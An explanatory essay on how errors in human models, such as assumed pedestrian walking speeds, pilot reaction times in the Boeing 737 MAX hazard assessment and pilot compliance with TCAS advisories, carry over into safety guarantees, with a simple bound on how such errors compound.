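# How safety guarantees for human-AI systems inherit the errors of their simulated humans

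## What a safety claim assumes about the people in the system

A safety guarantee is a claim, proved or estimated, that a system will avoid a stated harm under stated assumptions. Many systems that need such a guarantee include people, such as pilots, drivers, pedestrians, patients, and chatbot users. Engineers cannot put a person in a proof, and they can test a system with only a few people for a short time, so they use a stand-in called a human model. It may be a single number, a diagram of the steps in a task, a program that imitates memory and attention, or a language model told to play a customer.

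Pedestrian crossings use a very simple model of a person. Signal timings in the UK and the US typically assume a walking speed of 1.2 metres per second, so a road 5 metres wide gets 4.2 seconds of green. That is long enough for a pedestrian who walks at that speed and sets off at once. In *Why didn't the senior citizen cross the road?*, Western, Withall and colleagues (2025) looked at 1,110 people over 65 with limited mobility. Their average speed was 0.77 metres per second, at which the same road takes 6.5 seconds to cross, and only 17 of them walked at 1.2 or faster. These people were frail or nearly frail and were walking indoors at a comfortable pace, and someone in the middle of a road can hurry. But the gap is not limited to frail people. When Webb, Bell and colleagues (2017), in *Crossing the road in time*, analysed 31,015 measurements from English people aged 60 and over, 10% were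 fast enough.

### The form of a guarantee

Let S be the machine, H the human model and P the property that the engineers want, such as "no collision". A proof can establish

S ∥ H ⊨ P

which reads: S, running together with H, satisfies P. A simulation supports the statistical version, that S with H violates P with a probability of at most, say, 0.001. What goes into service is S together with R, a real person. To get from H to R one needs a further premise, that R behaves like H in every respect that matters to P, and nothing inside the proof supports that premise.

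The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are also true. If the human model H is wrong, the proof is still valid but its application is unsound, so rechecking the proof will not uncover the mistake.

In assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers verify a software component only for inputs that meet a written specification. Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, point out that when a robot works with a person, the person supplies the input. If the person does something outside the specification, the guarantee no longer applies, though the robot may still behave well.

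This worry predates modern AI. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) asked whether a proof of correctness would have helped the American early-warning system that mistook the rising moon for a missile attack in 1960. He answered that such proofs should not reassure anyone because, as Ladkin summarises the argument, verification has no bearing on how the model relates to the world. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies much the same point to AI systems, and adds that knowing one component works correctly does not establish that the whole system is safe.

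In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a way to guarantee safety using a world model (a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world), a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves or bounds the AI's compliance with the specification, assuming the world model is accurate. They expect that the world model will often have to include people, and they doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

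That seems right, within limits, since an ordinary road test also relies on assumptions, though they are less visible. In their example, a car that drives a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once in a million miles, but that inference may no longer hold if human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. World models with formal guarantees are still a research goal, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists them among the methods that need work.

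### Partner, standard, source

Human models do three different jobs in safety claims, and an error does different damage in each.

A partner's actions change what happens in the system. In *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023), ten people played a computer game with a robot, eight rounds with each of three robot policies. The researchers had planned one policy around a few high-quality human actions. When a player made a mistake and went back to the toolbox to fix it, the robot using this policy had no plan for the move and got stuck in a loop. None of the players picked it as the robot they felt comfortable with.

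Some models of humans serve only as a standard for judging the system. For example, the developer of an automated car may have to show that it avoids every crash that a competent and careful driver would avoid, with a model of such a driver used to determine which crashes those are. If the model reacts more slowly than competent drivers do, the car can pass a test it should fail. This error doesn't affect how the car drives, so finding it requires comparing the model with real drivers rather than watching the car.

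A person in the system may serve as a source of information, telling the machine what they want or which answer is true. In reward inference, a program estimates a person's goals from their actions, which requires a model of how goals lead to actions. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that arbitrarily small errors in the human model can produce large errors in the inferred goal. It also proves that under added assumptions, including one about the mathematical shape of the human's behaviour (log-concavity), the error in the goal grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. In the paper's experiments, better human models did give better estimates. When the estimate is badly off, the machine may carry out its plan flawlessly and still pursue something that nobody wanted.

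### What engineers use as human models

The reason for using models at all is mostly cost. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, cite an estimate that an automated car would have to drive billions of miles before anyone could be confident of its safety statistics. Their survey, written with aviation in mind, divides human models into descriptive ones in plain language, computational ones that a computer can run, and formal ones that support proofs. The main types in use, some of them outside the survey, are these:

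- Fixed parameters, such as a walking speed or a reaction time. The hazard assessment of Boeing's 737 MAX relied on assumptions of this sort about pilots.
- Task models, which break an activity down into smaller and smaller actions. Analysts can translate them for model checking, an automatic search through every state that a formal model can reach, to see whether a property ever fails.
- Cognitive architectures, such as ACT-R and Soar: programs with fixed mechanisms for memory, attention and action, meant to reproduce human performance.
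- Task networks, in which each task carries a workload and a probability of failure. Repeated random runs show where the operator, the person who runs or supervises the machine, has too much to do.
- Work-practice simulations, which try to include what people at work actually do, with conversations, interruptions and workarounds.
- Formulas for choice, which assign a probability to each action, often a higher one to actions that serve the person's goals better.
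- Simulated users, now usually language models, which play the user in a test or in training.

Wang and Pinto report that general-purpose models such as cognitive architectures take a lot of work to build and are "rather brittle", while models built from random processes are easier to construct but generalise poorly to other tasks. Of the twelve entries in their comparison of formal models, only one can handle probabilities. A model without probabilities gives no way to state how often real people may depart from it. They also warn that uncertainty about the model can make the results of an analysis incorrect.

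### How a human model can be wrong

Misspecification is a difference between the human model and real people that is built into the model, so running more simulations does not reduce it. The mildest kind is a wrong parameter. For example, the crossing signal's model has the right sort of pedestrian but the wrong walking speed. A better measurement would correct the average speed, but a single number would still leave out the variation. Kress-Gazit and colleagues doubt that a model of a "typical" human exists.

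A behaviour missing from the human model is harder to fix, because adjusting the model's numbers won't add it. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (2021) reports a simulation of a roundabout where a robot met a type of distracted person its human model did not cover. A version of the robot that trusted the model completely had a collision rate of 25%, because the person acted outside the range of actions it had prepared for.

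The same thing happened on a public road on 18 March 2018, when a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. The investigators wrote that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Fortune, 2019). Pedestrians were not rare on that stretch of road, which has no sidewalk. A count that June found 66 in a day, though a nearby musical event probably raised the number.

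The safety argument for that car included a second human model, an attentive operator, which poorly described somebody who spends whole shifts watching a car drive itself. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system determined that a collision was imminent and beyond what its braking was designed to avoid, and the design relied on the operator to respond. She had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of vigilance in people who supervise a machine that seldom needs them, and found that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk.

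Wang and Pinto note that safety analysis has traditionally counted the operator only as a mitigation that catches the machine's failures and has none of its own. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, this leads designers to pass difficult decisions to operators, and the designers can then blame bad outcomes on misuse.

A person can change in response to the machine, so a model of that person that was accurate on the first day can become inaccurate. Kress-Gazit and colleagues mention operators who cut corners and pass closer to obstacles as they get used to a machine. A model can also become inaccurate because the person improves. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) analyses an algorithm that starts with a correct estimate of how a person weighs the evidence, which then becomes wrong because the person learns.

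It is hard to predict how much people will change, and the medical evidence is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, identified only one study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill after working with AI. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. The share of their unaided colonoscopies that found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI assistance became routine. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no significant loss among 13 Norwegian endoscopists after giving them the AI and then removing it. The experienced ones found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using the AI and 27.2% after it was removed. Neither study was randomised, and they measured different outcomes. The Norwegian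 estimate for experienced doctors is also imprecise enough to allow a moderate decline (an odds ratio between 0.76 and 1.12), so the two results conflict less than they appear to. If a safety claim depends on doctors' unaided skill, that skill would have to be measured again once the AI is in use.

### How far a small error can carry

Suppose the person makes T decisions while the system runs. At each decision, the human model assigns a probability to every available action. The real person also has a probability of taking each action, though nobody knows these exactly. The total variation distance between these two lists of probabilities, p and q, is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ Σ |pⱼ − qⱼ|. If the modelled driver brakes with probability 0.99 and swerves with probability 0.01, while the real driver brakes with probability 0.98 and swerves with probability 0.02, the distance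 is 0.01. Let e be the largest such distance across all decisions and all situations that can arise.

It is possible to draw the two choices jointly, each with its own correct probabilities, in such a way that they agree with probability at least 1 − e. Mathematicians call this a coupling. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), a paper on how AI agents learn by trial and error, uses one to compare two policies of the same agent, and the argument carries over to a modelled and a real person. Run S with H and S with R side by side, with the same chance events in the machine and its surroundings. As long as the choices agree, the two histories are identical. They agree at all T decisions with probability at least (1 − e)^T, and in that case either both runs fail or neither does. The failure probabilities can therefore differ only through the remaining cases:

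|P(S with R fails) − P(S with H fails)| ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^T

| Largest error per decision, e | T = 1 | T = 20 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.095 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

Suppose the claimed failure rate is 0.001, with e = 0.01 and T = 20. The claim then implies only that the rate with real people is below roughly 0.18. Ten million simulated runs would estimate the rate for the modelled person to within about 0.00001, but would not lower the 0.18 bound. Guaranteeing a real rate under 0.002 would require an e of about 0.00005, or one departure in 20,000 decisions. Even if the model predicts a single definite action each time, supporting that figure at 95% confidence would take some 60,000 observed decisions without an exception. Each type of situation would need that many observations, because e is a maximum and not an average.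 Dalrymple and colleagues give the same arithmetic for world models in general: if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a proof over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

This is an upper bound, and most systems will fall well below it. A system reaches it only if the modelled person never causes a failure and every departure from the model causes one.

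How far below depends on how much the person's choices matter. Suppose the real person replaces the modelled one a single decision at a time, and let d be the most that any one choice can change the probability of failure when the model makes the later choices. Each replacement shifts the failure probability by at most e × d, so all T together shift it by at most T × e × d. If d is 0.001, the example above gives 0.0002, a fifth of the claimed rate, and the claim still roughly holds. For the same reason, a large e may not matter. A model that fixes a reaction time at 3.0 seconds is completely wrong, by total variation distance, about a person who always takes 3.1, but the extra tenth of a second may not affect the probability of failure.

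Western and colleagues mention that some British crossings have sensors that hold the traffic until the road is clear. The assumed walking speed of 1.2 metres per second is just as wrong at these crossings, but a pedestrian who needs 6.5 seconds can finish crossing before the cars move.

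## Assumed pilot reactions in the 737 MAX hazard assessment

Sensors at a crossing protect a slow pedestrian whatever walking speed the engineers assumed, but in aircraft certification, the assumed behaviour of pilots helps determine how much protection engineers have to build in. An error about pilots therefore got into the design of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

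### From an assumed response to a required reliability

In a functional hazard assessment, a manufacturer works out what would happen to the aircraft if each of its functions failed, and assigns each failure a severity class. The severity often depends on how the pilots react. A control surface that moves by itself is a nuisance if the crew corrects it within seconds, but can destroy the aircraft if they don't. The class determines how rare the failure must be, and therefore how reliable the parts must be, whether the function may depend on a single sensor, and what the procedures and training must cover.

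| Class | Effect | Usual limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Reduced control or redundancy, or a clear increase in the crew's work | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too burdened to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion, and no single fault may cause it |

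A failure that analysts class as major can therefore occur 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. The definitions of severity refer to the crew's abilities. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, proposed to define a minor failure as one that requires only crew actions "well within their capabilities".

The relevant failure involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It countered the tendency of the MAX's engines, which were larger than those on earlier 737s, to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was already high. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors was enough to trigger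 it. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabilizer's movement with trim switches on the control wheel, but MCAS started again five seconds later if the reading stayed high.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions that Boeing reported using when it assessed what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake:

- Crews readily recognise an input they did not command, and can override it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
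- Countering the failure takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot acts immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
- Trained crews follow the procedures they have memorised for the failure.

Boeing used these assumptions for flight controls on all its models, not just the MAX. The NTSB found them consistent with federal regulations and with the FAA's flight test guide, which included the assumption that "the pilot will take immediate action" to reduce control forces. On this basis, Boeing classed an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major, even if MCAS moved the stabilizer as far as it could.

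### Where the four seconds came from

Engineers need to express an "immediate" reaction as a number before they can calculate with it. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, traced the number to guidance for test pilots. A test pilot knows which malfunction is coming, so the guidance tells them to wait before correcting it, often for 1 second of recognition time and 3 seconds of reaction time. Manufacturers seem to have turned this instruction into a design assumption that an airline pilot will respond correctly within 4 seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, so the expected movement before the pilot responded was about 1.1 degrees (0.27 × 4), which should have been easy to overcome.

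The panel found no studies that supported the guidance. The 3-second figure goes back decades, to a time when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Manufacturers did not have to justify an assumed recognition time of 1 second or more.

The limited evidence points to longer reaction times. Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024), in *Human Factors Information and Processes*, a review for the FAA, describe simulator studies from the early 1980s in which pilots took 2 to 3 seconds to notice an urgent alert, 5 to 6 to decide what to do and 1 to 2 to begin doing it. In those 8 to 11 seconds, MCAS would move the stabilizer by 2.2 to 3 degrees. Those pilots had an alert about the problem. In a later French study, a simulated aircraft automatically levelled off during a descent to keep its speed within limits. Only 7 of the 16 pilots assessed the situation correctly, and those 7 took 18 seconds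 on average, though many in the full group had little experience with automation. Pilots in early tests of collision avoidance systems reacted within 1 to 7 seconds, but those systems told them which way to fly. Cardosi and colleagues regard all simulator results as a best case.

### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing put pilots in an engineering simulator to assess the hazard. Its engineers moved the simulated stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would have. The trim wheel in the cockpit turned, the control column became heavier and the nose went down. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to see how pilots responded to the movement regardless of its cause, so it did not simulate causes such as a faulty angle-of-attack sensor.

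But the cause affected what pilots would experience. On the MAX, a false high reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the wing is about to lose lift, and triggered alerts that the captain's and first officer's instruments showed different airspeeds and altitudes. Pilots with a bad sensor therefore had to recognise several problems at once, instead of the single problem presented in the simulator, and work out which checklist came first. The NTSB concluded that neither Boeing's safety analysis nor its simulator tests had evaluated how this combination might affect the crew's choice of procedure.

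The regulator was also poorly placed to notice the problem. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, it had pilots re-evaluate the hazards in a simulator and kept the hazard classification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans to describe the extension. It also found that the FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, and that important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal documents. Nobody designed test cases for MCAS because it had not been marked for extra human factors scrutiny.

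The panel also objected to how Boeing calculated the probability of one MCAS failure. Boeing had classed the failure as hazardous, which limited its probability to 1 in 10 million per hour. It multiplied the probability of the failure by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight envelope (the range of speeds and manoeuvres it can fly), so the system itself could fail once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit. The 1 in 1,000 figure came from the flight test guide, where the panel thought it was meant for choosing test cases.

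### Three flights with a faulty sensor

If the assumptions had been right, a crew would have corrected the first unexpected movement at once and, if the stabilizer kept moving, followed the runaway stabilizer procedure. This procedure includes setting two cutout switches, which disconnects the electric trim and stops MCAS. The flight recorder data in the NTSB report show that none of the three crews responded as assumed.

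The first was a Lion Air crew in Indonesia in October 2018. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and the stick shaker ran for the entire flight. The crew countered several MCAS inputs before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain then set the switches to cutout. When the captain put them back to normal, the problem returned almost immediately, so the captain cut the trim out again. The crew flew on with manual trim and landed. They came closest to the assumed response, but only after several activations.

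On 29 October, a different crew took off in the same aircraft. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabilizer for 10 seconds. They trimmed back, and about 5 seconds later MCAS started again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive, and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The crew countered each input, but only partly for the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

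When the Ethiopian Airlines crew took off on 10 March 2019, their left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right. MCAS moved the stabilizer for 9 seconds. The captain started to trim back about 3 seconds after it stopped, or about 12 seconds after it began, but corrected only part of the movement. He fully countered a second MCAS input, and the crew then talked about the cutout switches and appear to have used them. The aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the control column. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the switches were no longer set to cutout. MCAS activated again 5 seconds later, the nose dropped, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

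The human model would still have been wrong if it had assumed a reaction time of 12 seconds instead of 4. The calculation covered a single MCAS activation, whereas the second Lion Air crew had to respond correctly more than 20 times. Boeing also expected crews to recognise a *continuous* nose-down movement as a runaway stabilizer, but this movement kept stopping and starting. The model also did not account for a crew who used the cutout switches before the aircraft was back in trim. That crew would then have to trim the aircraft by turning a wheel by hand, which takes more force as speed increases. The trim wheel in Boeing's simulator did not reproduce those forces when the Joint Authorities Technical Review tried it.

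### How much the crews' performance matters

The crews and their training arguably also contributed. One crew landed an aircraft with the same fault. On 7 November 2018, after the first crash and four months before the Ethiopian crew took off, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms of a false sensor reading and told pilots to leave the switches at cutout for the rest of the flight.

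Ethiopia's investigators attributed that accident to MCAS in their final report in December 2022, and the NTSB publicly disagreed with part of their account. The NTSB accepted that MCAS was part of the probable cause but argued that the crew could have recovered the aircraft using the procedures in place at the time. It criticised how the crew used the electric trim and managed thrust, and it faulted the airline for not preparing its pilots for this failure. *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX* (Sumwalt, 2019), the NTSB chairman's testimony to the US Senate, reports that Indonesia's investigators also made recommendations to Lion Air as well as to Boeing and the FAA.

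The NTSB may well be right about the Ethiopian crew, but that does not justify the classification. Suppose a failure occurs as often as the major class allows, once in 100,000 flight hours, and nine crews in ten recover from it. The failure would then destroy an aircraft once in a million hours, which is 1,000 times the limit for a catastrophe. Meeting the limit would require that no more than one crew in 10,000 fail to recover, which is a much stronger claim than that a competent crew can save the aircraft. According to ThePrint, the Indonesian investigators found that regulations did not require manufacturers to consider human failure when calculating the probability of a system failure.

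### What became of the recommendations

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It asked the FAA to have Boeing redo the MAX assessments that assumed an immediate and correct response, this time considering every alert that might accompany the failure, and to change the design, procedures or training where needed. It asked the FAA to require the same for all other transport airplanes certified in the US, and to tell foreign regulators about the problem. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots and to write those methods into its regulations and guidance. Finally, it asked the FAA to set design standards for tools that help pilots identify the most urgent failure, and to require that such tools be installed.

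Congress took up much of this in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. According to the statutory notes published by govinfo, the Act orders an expert review of the assumed response times, specifically covering failures that set off several, possibly conflicting, alerts. Under the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements*, the FAA may not certify a new transport airplane unless the manufacturer has used realistic response times, based on test data or other technical validation. However, this ban takes effect only after the FAA has issued whatever regulations it considers necessary following the expert review. The April 2026 text still contains that condition.

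Since 27 December 2022, new transport airplanes have been required to have an alerting system that helps the crew prioritise, unless the manufacturer applied for certification before 27 December 2020.

Progress on validating assumed pilot reactions has been slow. In *FAA Human Factors and Systems Safety Activities* (2021), Abbott, the agency's chief adviser on flight deck human factors, announced a literature review on how quickly pilots respond to alerts. Three years later, Cardosi and colleagues reported finding little published data, partly because manufacturers treat theirs as proprietary. They also reported that no valid method existed for reliably predicting what pilots will do in actual operations.

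The test-pilot guidance also appears to remain in place. The FAA's *Human Factors in Aircraft Certification Service (AIR)*, a list of guidance last updated in September 2025, still includes the same editions of the two circulars whose response times the panel criticised in 2019. The list is not entirely reliable, since it also shows an old edition of the circular on system safety assessment. The newer edition, *AC 25.1309-1B*, has a section on justifying assumptions and data sources.

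Manufacturers have produced some of their own methods through the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA). After the MAX accidents, GAMA (2023) made recommendations on twelve topics, including pilot response time. According to GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group*, it followed these in December 2024 with a method for predicting crew errors and in December 2025 with a guide to choosing representative test pilots.

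The FAA has also brought airline pilots of varied experience, including pilots from foreign airlines, into the evaluations that determine training requirements, as FLYING's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* reported. Some FAA staff interviewed by Cardosi and colleagues worried that foreign pilots would make the results harder to interpret, because the agency does not control their training. This does complicate the test, but airlines around the world fly these aircraft, and the test can measure the variation among their pilots only if it includes that variation. Tests that need pilots usually involve only two or three crews in addition to the FAA's own. Even if three randomly chosen crews all responded correctly, the true failure rate could be as high as 63% at 95% confidence.

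Boeing could repair the MAX without better data on pilots. The safety issues listed in the FAA's (2022) review summary included MCAS's use of a single sensor, its repeated commands, and how far it could move the stabilizer. The revised software compares both sensors, activates only once for each high reading, and lets pilots counter it with the control column alone.

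## Pilot compliance in simulations of collision avoidance systems

Cardosi and colleagues found little published data on how quickly pilots respond to alerts, but collision warnings are an exception. Aircraft transmit these warnings to radar stations on the ground, so researchers can compare the instruction a pilot received with what the aircraft did next. The records show that pilots follow the instructions much less reliably than the standard simulations assume. They also show that a simulation can use the right average compliance rate and still understate the risk.

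### The standard pilot

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which all large passenger and cargo aircraft must carry, tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and estimates when each will come closest. It first issues a traffic alert, so the pilots can prepare and look for the other aircraft. If the danger remains, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction about vertical movement only. The instruction may be to climb or descend, normally at 1,500 feet per minute, to level off, or just to avoid certain vertical speeds.

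An advisory has to come early enough for the pilot to carry it out, so its timing depends on a model of how the pilot responds. *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2018) describes the standard model, in which the pilot starts to respond after 5 seconds and accelerates the aircraft vertically at 0.25 g until it reaches the required vertical speed. If the advisory changes, the pilot responds after 2.5 seconds. According to *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool*, the assumed acceleration then rises to 0.35 g for the most urgent changes, such as a reversal from climb to descend.

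At 0.25 g, an aircraft in level flight needs about 3.1 seconds to reach a climb of 1,500 feet per minute, so it gets there about 8 seconds after the advisory. It then gains 25 feet every second. A pilot who starts 4 seconds late is therefore 100 feet lower than the model predicts when the aircraft pass. This difference can change whether a simulation counts a near mid-air collision, which it does when two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

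### How simulations measure the benefit

Near mid-air collisions are too rare to show how well TCAS works, so engineers simulate them. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) tested TCAS 7.1 on more than eight million encounters derived from recorded flights. An earlier study from the same laboratory, *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009), drew 500,000 encounters from a statistical model of American air traffic. The model was based on nine months of radar data, with 24 million flight hours and 393,077 real encounters. Only about 3 in 1,000 such encounters would end in a near mid-air collision without TCAS, so the study sampled dangerous encounters more often than they occur and gave each one less weight to compensate.

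They ran each encounter with and without TCAS and calculated the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with TCAS) / P(near mid-air collision without TCAS)

A ratio of 0 would mean that TCAS prevents every near collision, and a ratio of 1 would mean that it makes no difference. The simulated pilots either responded exactly as the standard model specifies or ignored every advisory. The European column below comes from earlier simulations that Espindle and colleagues reprinted for comparison.

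| Simulated encounter | Risk ratio, American traffic | Risk ratio, European traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft have TCAS and both pilots respond | 1.59% | 2.0% |
| Both aircraft have TCAS and one pilot ignores it | 9.61% | 20.2% |
| Only one aircraft has TCAS and its pilot responds | 12.29% | 22.1% |

When one pilot ignores the advisory, the risk is six times as high in American traffic and ten times as high in European traffic, where more aircraft are climbing or descending. TCAS causes some of the extra near collisions, because a pilot who obeys can fly into the path of one who doesn't. In the American simulations, these induced cases rose from 0.31% to 4.27% of the original risk.

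The table leaves out encounters in which both pilots ignore their advisories, where the risk is the same as without TCAS. Suppose each pilot complies with probability c, independently of the other pilot and of the type of encounter. The American figures then give a risk ratio of

c² × 1.59% + 2c(1 − c) × 9.61% + (1 − c)² × 100%

This is 4% at 90% compliance and about 17% at 66%, which is more than ten times the figure for two standard pilots. Most of the 17% comes from encounters in which both pilots ignore their advisories, although these make up only about one encounter in nine.

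Version 7.1 was partly a response to pilots who did not behave as the designers expected. Monitoring in Europe between 2001 and 2005 found that many pilots who heard "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" changed their vertical speed in the wrong direction. The new version replaced those words with "Level off, level off". It also improved the logic for reversing an advisory when one aircraft doesn't follow it, a weakness that investigators linked to the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen in Germany. With one unresponsive pilot, these changes lowered the American risk ratio only slightly, from 9.85% to 9.61%, so how often pilots comply still affects the risk far more than which version they have.

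### What pilots do

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) studied nine million flight hours of radar data for EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe. They examined 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds, and could judge the pilots' response to 1,032 of them. Eight seconds after the advisory, pilots had responded correctly in 38% of these cases and flown in the opposite direction in 34%. Their response was too weak in 24% and excessive in the rest.

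Most of the pilots in the 34% figure probably did not manoeuvre the wrong way, although IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international federation of air traffic controllers, repeated it as the share who "manoeuvred in the opposite direction". Of the 348 responses in this category, 315 were to level-off advisories, which usually go to aircraft that are climbing or descending fast. Typical vertical speeds were above 2,100 feet per minute. A pilot climbing at 2,100 feet per minute who matched the standard model exactly would wait 5 seconds, reduce the climb for 3 seconds, and still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute when the researchers took their measurement.

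Michalski and Drozdowski later added a second method, which accounts for the pilot's reaction time and the aircraft's speed when the advisory came. By this method, pilots were following 55% of advisories at 8 seconds and responding weakly to another 31%. Only 1% of responses were in the opposite direction, with just one among the 759 level-off advisories. The researchers think the first method may overcount opposite responses, but they would need data from the aircraft's recorders to confirm this.

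Compliance with climb and descend advisories was poor by either method, reaching about a third at best whether it was measured after 8, 12 or 16 seconds.

The American figures are higher, at least partly because the test for compliance is easier to meet. *TCAS Operational Performance Assessment in the U.S. National Airspace* (Olson and Olszta, 2010) estimated compliance at 41% for climb advisories and 59% for descend advisories, according to Londner and Moss. In their own data, Londner and Moss found 58% and 69% after excluding approaches to parallel runways. They counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, although the advised rate is 1,500.

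Compliance can be measured in more than one way, even in a simulator that records everything. In Pritchett and Fleming (2013), *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, pilots complied for an average of 96.6% of the time that an advisory was active, but they complied from start to finish in only 68% of runs. A safety analyst could justify using either figure as the compliance rate in a simulation.

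### Advisories when nothing is wrong

Ignoring an advisory is often harmless, because many advisories come when the aircraft are already safely separated. In the United States, air traffic rules commonly put aircraft flying by instruments 500 feet above or below aircraft flying by sight. TCAS can issue an advisory whenever it projects a vertical gap of less than about 600 feet, so this normal separation can trigger one. Olszta and Olson (2011), in *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories*, analysed 36,689 advisories around five large American urban areas and concluded that about three quarters may have occurred when aircraft were normally and safely separated. Most of these required little or no change of course.

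Europe has a similar problem with aircraft that approach their assigned altitude quickly. As Drozdowski and Michalski (2020) explain in *What's going on up there*, TCAS doesn't account for the pilot's plan to level off 1,000 feet from the next aircraft, so it projects the climb onwards and predicts a conflict. About two thirds of the advisories in their data were level-off advisories. A pilot who responds late to one of these, but levels off as planned, has broken the procedure while staying 1,000 feet from the other aircraft. Drozdowski and Michalski said their study could not determine whether poor compliance made flying less safe.

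Pilots might therefore be ignoring mainly the advisories that don't matter, in which case the low compliance rates would exaggerate the danger, or they might be ignoring the ones that matter most. The average compliance rate is the same in both cases, so the simulation needs to model how compliance varies between encounters.

### A model with the right average

To measure that variation, Londner and Moss used recordings from American radars between 2008 and 2016, mostly around large airports. They kept encounters between two aircraft in which the first advisory was to climb or descend, and removed formation flights, military flights, and encounters in which the advisory reversed. This left 80,955 encounters.

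For each one they recorded the type of aircraft, the airspace, the distance between the aircraft, their relative courses and altitudes, and several other features. They then fitted a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows between variables show which ones depend directly on which others. The method for finding the arrows searches for a structure that represents the data well while staying reasonably simple. In the network they chose, the pilot's response depends directly on five features:

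- whether the advisory would reverse the aircraft's current climb or descent
- whether the aircraft were approaching parallel runways
- whether the advisory was to climb or to descend
- the horizontal distance between the aircraft
- the aircraft's vertical speed.

Once these five features are known, the others add nothing to the network's prediction, so a lookup table with one compliance probability for each combination of the five is enough. Pilots complied with 56% of advisories overall, but with only 29% of those that required them to reverse their vertical direction, and with 7% of those that required a reversal during a parallel approach. This is understandable, since pilots on parallel approaches often have the other aircraft in sight, and a climb would usually mean abandoning the landing.

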